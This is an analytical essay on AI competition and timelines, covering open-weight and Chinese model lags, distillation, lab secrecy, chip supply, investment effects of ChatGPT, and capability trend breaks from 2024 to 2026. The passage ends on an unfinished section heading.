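Most published estimates of the lag compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. Epoch AI reports average gaps on the ECI for open-weight models, and for Chinese models compared with American ones.

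| Date | Who is behind | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | 3 months on average, or 7 points | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 95 days at release | Raschka |
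| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 175 days at release | Raschka |

The measured lag depends on the day chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags measured on release days therefore make followers look closer than they usually are.

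The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, a gap that goes back to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But this means only that GPT-4o was the first closed model to score at least as high as Llama, and it may have scored much higher. SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip industry research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that an open model caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. That lag of seven months is the better figure for judging how far ahead GPT-4o was.

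In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the best American systems. Three months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took Kimi K3 as a sign that this lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3's lag of 95 days is much shorter than eight months, but it is about the same as the average Epoch AI found for open-weight models in October 2025. Part of the apparent collapse therefore probably comes from comparing different companies on different tests.

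Followers tend to be further behind on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Gaps are also wider on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly eight to ten months on private ones, compared with four to six months on public ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally.

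### The closest rivals

If one leading American lab pulls ahead, the next to reach the same level is usually another leading American lab, not one of these followers.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The two models score 155.3 and 155.9 in Epoch AI's data. Google passed both two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 156.6. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have copied the other's unreleased model, though each may have learned from the other's earlier models. If they worked independently on this last step, neither moved the public frontier by more than a few days.

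By the end of April, the best generally available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another. That gap equals three to four months of progress at the recent pace and is well inside the margins of error. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows similar gaps on a different scale, with OpenAI at 60, Google and Anthropic at 57, and the best open-weight models at 54. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' main index in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

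Similar release dates don't always mean similar abilities, though. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* points to GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released within a week of Opus 4.6. Z.ai seems to have built it independently, since nobody suggested that it had borrowed from Anthropic, but GLM-5 hadn't caught up with Opus 4.6. It scored only 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, almost nine points lower, which is more than seven months of progress at the recent pace.

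All of these lags are also calculated from release dates. A lab may have had a model for months before releasing it, and if labs wait for different periods, the order of release may differ from the order of discovery.

### How long it took to match GPT-3 and o1

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months, but did not describe it publicly for another year, so outsiders could have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind rather than seven. According to Rethink Priorities, it took 23 months for anyone to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and openly release a model as good, which Meta did in May 2022 with OPT-175B.

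By then, such a model was much cheaper to build. The final training run for OPT-175B cost roughly $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, and Meta needed a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Better chips probably account for part of the saving, but Meta also knew exactly what it was trying to build.

GPT-3's effect could be larger than the seven-month gap between it and Gopher, because DeepMind had seen GPT-3. Cottier thinks this saved DeepMind six months. Adding that to the gap gives about 13 months, close to the 11 months by which he thinks GPT-3 came early. The agreement may be luck, since his range for the six months would allow a total anywhere from 8 to 25 months. He estimated that another lab was only about six months away from independent discovery, perhaps because finding the scaling laws alone would have counted.

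Other labs matched o1 faster. OpenAI released the first versions on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Interconnects calls this an extremely quick change of direction, faster than many American companies managed. R1 matched those first versions but not the full o1, which OpenAI had released on 17 December. In Epoch AI's data, Google was the next company to move the frontier beyond the full o1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March, three and a half months after the full o1's release.

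These dates show how long rivals needed once they knew that reasoning models worked. If that knowledge saved them about six months, as Cottier guesses for GPT-3, then OpenAI brought reasoning models forward by about ten months. The replication times are also consistent with a figure nearer four months, which is possible if several labs were already close to committing to the approach.

### How the leader's work reaches its rivals

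Papers are the most familiar way for rivals to catch up. Before Meta released OPT-175B, labs mostly obtained models like GPT-3 through their own incremental research, building on published ideas. Once anyone could get a full model, copying became easier. Even a paper that doesn't explain how to build a model can save a rival time, because its results show which experiments are worth the computing power.

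Researchers who move to a new lab bring knowledge that papers leave out. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, and one outside observer guessed that the company had matched it internally by mid-2021, about six months after starting. If so, the replication was very fast, but it doesn't show how soon people who had never worked on GPT-3 would have built an equivalent model.

A released product reveals less about the method, but it shows that the goal is achievable. Researchers at another lab can test the product, see where it improves, and work out which techniques would produce those improvements. Interconnects describes Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI has. A lab can save a lot of money if its rivals have already learned which ingredients matter.

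The most disputed route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

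In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the first versions of o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using its answers to train another model. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query repeatedly in training.

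It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

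Both sides have an interest in how Chinese progress is explained. The US government wants its limits on chip exports to look effective, and distillation could explain the progress without the limits having failed. Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The technical evidence favours a mixed account. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, so a company that relied on it alone would struggle to get within three months of the frontier. But Chinese labs have come close with very little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. If the Chinese companies had to discover everything themselves, a gap of only a few months would be surprising at that level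 of spending.

The more a follower relies on distillation, the less we can infer from its lag about what would have happened without the leader, because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Epoch AI's data are consistent with such dependence, since every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

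Distillation makes Chinese progress depend heavily on the American frontier, but much less on any one American lab. If a Chinese company saves months by training on answers from Claude, Anthropic isn't responsible for all the months saved. If Anthropic did not exist, the company could train on answers from OpenAI's or Google's models, which are about as good, and would lose little time.

### What secrecy changes

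Labs appear to think their unpublished knowledge would be valuable to rivals. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers, and a British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused for the same reason in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and added that the material was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy and said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

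The refusal suggests that Anthropic expects leaks to save its rivals some time, but it doesn't show how much. Protecting a lead of even a few weeks might be commercially worth the embarrassment. A lab that worries about dangerous AI also has a safety reason to keep such information secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

If secrecy works, it keeps a gain within one company. Whether the dangerous level then arrives any later depends on which lab would have reached it first. Suppose Lab A makes a discovery that saves six months of work toward that level, and the full saving lasts. Without the discovery, A would have reached the level in month 36. The table shows how the discovery changes the arrival date, given three possible dates for A's rival, Lab B, to reach the level.

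| B's date without the discovery | If A keeps the discovery secret | If A publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Month 40 | 6 months early | 6 months early |
| Month 33 | 3 months early | 6 months early |
| Month 28 | No change | 6 months early |

In the top row, A would have been first anyway, so secrecy lengthens its lead but does not delay the dangerous level. In the bottom row, B is so far ahead that A's discovery matters only if B learns of it. Secrecy therefore limits the acceleration most when the lab that makes the discovery is behind. A lab in front can use its own discoveries to go faster, and if AI does much of its research, it can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

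The table leaves out what A learns from others. If A publishes, rivals may improve the method and publish their improvements, which A can then build on. If every lab kept its methods secret, the field would lose that exchange, and labs might waste months rediscovering what others had already found. Secrecy by every lab could therefore slow the field even when secrecy by the leader alone would not.

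Labs have found it easier to delay the spread of an idea than to prevent it. OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, both partly out of concern about misuse. These delays probably slowed imitators considerably. OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it had trained the model, but DeepSeek produced a model comparable to the first versions in only about four months. For reasoning models, knowing that the approach worked may have helped rivals more than the details would have.

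Some newer advantages may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train their models directly on feedback from users as they work. A rival could understand the method but lack the millions of users it relies on. If more progress comes from advantages like this, less of one lab's gain will spread to others, and when AI reaches the dangerous level will depend more on what that lab does next.

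A lab could hide an advance most completely by not selling the improved model. But it would then lose the income from that model and give investors one less reason to pay for more chips.

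## Whether one lab changes the supply of chips and money

A lab that sells a better model earns money to buy chips, and its success may persuade investors and rivals to buy more. If this spending only changes who gets the chips that factories were already going to make, supply grows on the same schedule and an early gain erodes. If it leads factories to make more, the extra chips come early and the gain lasts. In the earlier worked example, a six-month gain shrank to 1.2 months after three years when all growth in research effort followed a fixed schedule, and stayed at six months when none did.

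### What limits the supply of chips

The processor in an AI chip comes from a factory that can make extremely small circuits, usually one of TSMC's. It needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only three companies make this memory in quantity. Another plant then joins the processor and memory in a single package, a delicate step that requires its own equipment. Finally, the chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling.

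The scarcest of these inputs limits how many chips can be made. If packaging plants can finish only 100,000 chips a month, extra memory doesn't raise output, and a lab that buys 10,000 more chips that month leaves 10,000 fewer for other customers.

Demand reached these limits in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. If suppliers could have expanded immediately, they would have met the extra demand with more chips at roughly the old price. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 1 and part of a second xAI site will together cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. xAI had already installed the chips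 in Colossus 1, so that part of the deal moved computing power from one frontier lab to another.

A lab can get more computing power in several ways, and the quick ones add little to the world's supply.

| How a lab gets more computing power | Delay | Effect on total supply |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips that another company already uses | Short, since the chips are in place | None at first |
| Installing chips that factories have already made | About three months in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year | Puts idle chips to work |
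| Signing contracts for new data centres | Several years to reach full size | More chips, if suppliers order more |
| Waiting for a new generation of hardware | About two years from the announced launch to most of the installation | More and better chips |
| Paying for new chip or memory factories | Several years | More chips |

The installation times come from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The contracts include Anthropic's April 2026 agreements with Amazon and Google, which add capacity over several years. For new hardware, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* considers an Nvidia system announced for 2027. Nesov expects only a fraction of the eventual systems to be installed by the end of 2028 and most in 2029, though he thinks urgency might make late 2028 possible. In that case, strong demand would bring installation forward by months rather than years. Until the system arrives,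 companies without huge numbers of Google's chips may be unable to offer the next size of flagship model to all their users.

The total is nevertheless growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts yearly growth at 2.6-fold as of November 2026, and at 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents. Yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70 percent a year.

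### Taking chips from other uses

A successful lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply because other kinds of companies use many of the chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs systems such as those that choose advertisements and social media posts. A lab that outbids these users gets more computing power for frontier AI without anyone building a new chip factory.

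OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, and Anthropic's has probably grown faster. Suppose the two together start with 20 percent of the world's total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and would reach about 80 percent within five.

Now suppose one lab's success brings this whole shift forward by six months, without changing the total. At any date before they run out of chips to take over, the two labs have about 15 percent more compute than they would otherwise have had:

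(4/3)^0.5 ≈ 1.15

At their usual pace, they would have added that 15 percent in a little over five weeks, so bringing the shift forward by six months puts their compute only about five weeks ahead. Even this advantage ends once they have taken over nearly all the available chips, because their compute then depends on total supply, which hasn't changed. As with the overhang that Christiano describes, labs can take over idle or less valuable chips only once.

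Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. If none of Anthropic's chips would have existed without the company, the world's stock would have been 6 percent smaller. Because the stock triples every year, that amounts to a delay of about three weeks. The same calculation for OpenAI's 1.7 million gives about five weeks. Most of these chips would have existed anyway, so the true figures are lower. A lab can bring the world's chip supply forward by months only if it changes how much other companies spend.

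### The argument over ChatGPT's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Paul Christiano tried to quantify this in early 2023 while arguing about RLHF. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano found this totally unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, let alone to investment in the company. He also thought people would soon have noticed what language models could do without ChatGPT, so it made more sense to ask how much investment had happened earlier because of it, and how much earlier. Habryka replied that he meant investment across the whole industry, much of it probably inside Google.

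Christiano then asked how much AI investment there was altogether. Habryka guessed $200 to $500 billion in 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that investment varied by about 50 percent between years, and that about half of this variation, or $50 to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that half, which seemed right to him because it was by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

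Christiano was probably happy to accept a 2 to 5 percent increase in investment once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining the term. He estimated that this increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total, including effects other than investment. He said that how much extra investment speeds up AGI depends on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth would have happened regardless, how quickly extra money becomes less useful, and how much skilled people matter.

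A rough calculation supports his order of magnitude. If investment grows by 70 percent a year, a 5 percent increase puts it about five weeks ahead:

52 × ln 1.05 / ln 1.7 ≈ 4.8 weeks

A 2 percent increase puts it two weeks ahead. Money is only one input to AI progress, so it is reasonable to expect the effect on AGI's arrival to be about half as large or less.

Habryka replied that this $10 billion would hasten AGI more than other AI spending. He had previously guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. Much of the new money would go fairly directly towards AGI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and expected the extra investment to lead to more investment later. Altogether, he estimated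 that AGI would come 8 to 16 weeks sooner.

Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the rest of Habryka's estimate comes from the race and from later investment. Neither had measured total investment, and the result depends heavily on it. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and that the major companies could sensibly invest only about $50 billion combined in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be a fifth of that, which by the same calculation would put investment about 18 weeks ahead.

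The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka looks larger when expressed as a persistence share, the fraction of the initial speed-up that remains when AGI arrives. Suppose, in line with Christiano's view, that the boom would otherwise have started with GPT-4, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano's estimate then implies that between 7 and 27 percent of the 15 weeks remains, while Habryka's implies that at least 50 percent does, and possibly slightly more than 100 percent. Habryka's estimate is easier to defend if the boom would otherwise have started much later than GPT-4.

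Another critic of AI labs has argued that launching a product early brings transformative AI forward by at least as many months as the launch was early, because the product attracts investment, talent and demand for chips, and AI then speeds up its own development. That would be a persistence share above 1, which requires investment to grow more after the early launch than it would have after a later one. If the later launch would have set off the same boom, the early launch only moves the boom forward by the months between them, and this mechanism can't raise the share above 1.

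Habryka worried even more about ChatGPT drawing in more companies, which could make regulation harder. A commenter replied that huge companies sometimes favour costly rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. If so, the entry of huge companies could eventually slow AI down.

### What the investment boom can tell us

Both estimates may seem far too small given what followed. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with starting the AI boom, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew about 70 percent a year. If 70 percent had been the normal rate before the jump too, the jump would have put sales more than a year and a half ahead of their old path. Sales kept growing from the new level, so investment doesn't simply return to a fixed schedule after a shock.

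But the size of the boom doesn't show how much sooner it happened because of ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off an equally large boom in March 2023, ChatGPT moved the boom forward by 15 weeks, whether sales doubled or quadrupled. At $1 trillion a year and 70 percent growth, the yearly rate of spending rises by about $10 billion each week. Moving the entire path of spending forward by Christiano's one to four weeks would therefore raise yearly spending in 2026 by $10 to $40 billion, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would raise it by roughly $80 to $150 billion. Both amounts are small enough compared with a total near $1 trillion that we can't tell from the growth since 2023 whose estimate was closer.

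Much of that growth also has other causes. Companies used chips for recommendations, biology, robotics and image generation as well as for chatbots. Reasoning models and programming agents brought in new customers years after ChatGPT. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Some of its customers would otherwise have bought OpenAI's or Google's programming tools, and some would have waited until those tools improved. Anthropic's contribution is only the spending that would otherwise have come later or not at all. ChatGPT itself depended on the transformer and GPT-3, so crediting the whole boom to each of the three would count the same money more than once.

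A repeat of 2023 would be much harder now. Quadrupling AI capital spending from $1 trillion would bring it to nearly 4 percent of world output, and current spending already uses most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. A striking success in 2026 can still redirect money between labs, but it has less room to multiply total spending than ChatGPT had.

### Decisions to delay a release

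OpenAI and Anthropic were both worried about this kind of acceleration before the boom. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, described the risk that a launch would intensify racing between labs, weaken safety standards and make advanced AI arrive sooner. Partly for this reason, OpenAI spent eight months on safety research and testing before the launch. It also consulted expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months or publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration.

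OpenAI went ahead without waiting the further six months. The safety report didn't convert the forecasts into weeks of earlier AGI, so the forecasts support the direction of Habryka's concern but not his number. The report also noted, from recent experience, that keeping publicity quiet does little when a new ability is easy to try. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched as a modest research preview, was an obvious example.

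Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company explained that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun offering Claude once it was closer to what the public could already use. If a release in summer 2022 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, holding Claude back postponed the boom by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

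On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to focus on security and alignment research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the recent pace, the world's AI computing power grows by about 12 percent in six weeks. Anthropic may therefore be able to train the model faster or train a larger one, so later models may be less than six weeks late.

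### Kaplan on compute and algorithms

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. If so, that weakens a common argument for expecting gains to wash out, which is that computing power sets the trend. He thinks a model's pretraining loss is now a much better guide to its abilities than the total compute used to train it. 机器之心 reports that he also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

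His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. If Anthropic's training runs had grown fourfold a year from that level, they would have exceeded 10²⁷ operations by spring 2026. Most of its 2026 models therefore used less than a tenth of the computation that trend suggested.

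The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic didn't get below 10²⁶ by leaving the second stage of training out of the count. But Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" doesn't rule out that the largest and strongest models used more. He supposes that one of these, Claude Fable 5, needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods give about three times as much capability for the same compute. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. These are guesses, but training compute could still matter a great deal for the strongest models.

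Anthropic may also be unusual in how efficiently it trains models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it is more efficient than its rivals, though it can't see their data. Anthropic wants regulators to lower the threshold for covering a large developer's models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and the disclosure supports its case. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurt the company competitively, and a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

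Other estimates match Kaplan's view that algorithms matter most. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to them. But Kaplan also thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need vast amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A lab's final training run can use a modest amount of compute, far less than the lab used to work out how to do it well.

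Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this point to METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Redwood Research's formula, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, shows roughly why. If labour and compute for experiments grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 percent of the research speed-up, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

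Anthropic had an incentive to increase its compute this way, but that doesn't prove it did. Its total spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, but that includes the cost of serving a fast-growing number of customers. If Tadepalli is right, compute accounts for much of what METR credited to AI labour. Some of that compute still resulted from improved capabilities, since Anthropic paid for it by selling better models.

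The supply of chips may also determine how useful an idea is. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that researchers had many of AI's foundational ideas in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the resources to use them. Davidson gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a training run of 10²⁰ operations might improve it fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Finding such a method early does little to bring later AI forward if labs still lack the chips to use it.

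Kaplan's account is therefore evidence against the claim that ever larger training runs set the pace of progress, but total computing power may still set it. A lab can now advance the frontier with a better method and no record-breaking training run, and its rivals can adopt that method without buying many more chips. McCandlish thinks progress may even speed up without much larger runs, as AI does more of the research into algorithms. But labs still need experiments to find better methods, and the number they can run depends partly on sales and partly on how many chips the factories can make.

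The supply of chips may eventually grow more slowly. Epoch AI argues that once the leading labs have taken over most of the world's AI computing power, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if capital spending more than doubles every year. With spending already at $1 trillion, that pace would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

Slower growth in chips would delay dangerous AI, but it would also make early gains last longer, because only growth that follows the calendar erodes them. Using Redwood's weight of 0.45 for compute, and assuming that only compute follows the calendar, the number of months gained halves about every 17 months if compute triples every year, but takes nearly four years to halve if compute grows by 50 percent a year.

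## What followed three jumps between 2024 and 2026

Those halving times come from a formula, and three jumps since 2024 provide a rough check on it. Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 ECI points a year and a new model scores seven points above that line, which puts it six months ahead. If the whole path has moved earlier, later models should stay about seven points above the old line. If progress returns to its trend, later models should drift back to the old line. The frontier is the highest score so far and can't fall, so after an immediate and complete return to trend, no model would beat the new one for six months. If AI-run research makes early gains grow, later models should follow a steeper line.

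In practice, a chart may not show which of these views is right. A line can get steeper because labs keep scaling up a new method, without any help from AI. Erosion can also be too slow to see. Even if all growth in research effort follows the calendar, 3.5 of the six months would be left after a year under the earlier assumptions. Later models would then be four points above the old line instead of seven, a difference of about the margin of error on a single score.

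### Reasoning models, September 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. Growth nearly doubled, from 8.3 points a year on the first line to 15.5 on the second. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, but two lines fitted better than one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

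The best-fitting date for the bend is 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the 90 percent interval ends on 19 August, also before its release. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the early date is probably a product of the method. When two lines have to meet, a sudden jump followed by faster growth shows up as a bend before the jump. In a newer chart, Epoch AI fits one line to record-setting models without reasoning, which rises by 6 points a year, and another to those with reasoning, which rises by 14. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview came out. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024, so a jump in September would produce a bend at roughly the time the method found one. Reinforcement learning may also have helped before o1. Some people suspected that it had contributed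 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, because the model was so good at programming.

The frontier has not returned to its earlier trend. If non-reasoning models had kept improving at their old pace, the best one would have scored about 144 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, scores 162.5. A one-time jump followed by growth at the old pace would have given about 148, so growth after the jump must have been faster too.

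That faster growth could still be temporary. Labs began with small reinforcement learning runs, so they could increase the compute for them very quickly until it matched the compute used for pretraining. After that, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. One LessWrong commenter estimated that if the boost ended soon, it would have moved the older trend forward once, by less than a year. There was no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. None of the models released over the following two months beat Fable 5 on the index, but gaps of that length are normal.

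Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to earlier models and checking its forecasts against later ones. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The time horizon is how long a software task takes a person if a model can complete it half the time. A one-off jump plus a line two to three times as steep as before described these three measures best. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

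The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The other three measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so models are easier to train on them this way. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the ECI suggests. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could be too little to detect a real change.

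Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizon for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models went through this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes, and late 2024. The time horizon probably overstates their progress in that period, which would make the later speed-up larger than it appears.

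*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The horizons changed a good deal, but their doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Two labs, two speed-ups

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the frontier by lab instead of treating it as a single line, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024, overtook the others and more or less became the frontier. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025, when its own twofold speed-up allowed it to catch up. Each lab sped up once, at a different time, so the frontier did not double its pace twice.

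Rates calculated from the first and last scores of each period, using Epoch AI's data, broadly agree.

| Lab | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

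OpenAI's best score also rose by nearly 14 points in the four months between the first two rows, so no single ratio describes its speed-up well. Anthropic's earlier rate varied somewhat too. Its best score rose at about 17 points a year in the eight months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and at about 9 points a year in the seven months after.

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. nostalgebraist asks why the acceleration shouldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

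If that is right, a method seems to have spread from one lab to another. Anthropic had moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success. But it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and didn't speed up until that autumn, so having the idea was not enough. It may also have needed more chips, or time to build the training tasks for such models.

The same dates are weak evidence about replacement. To show that Anthropic would have filled OpenAI's place, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done without seeing o1, and we can't infer that from its later speed-up.

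The third possibility is that coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up. If so, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because its staff have similar tools. Its public scores leave unclear whether it did. They rose at about 18 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026, but its next major model, in July, set no record. The spread of the method is at least as good an explanation as coding agents, and both could have contributed.

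Anthropic's catch-up did not slow the frontier, whichever explanation of its timing is right. The frontier stayed far above its trend from before reasoning models, even as OpenAI lost much of its lead.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

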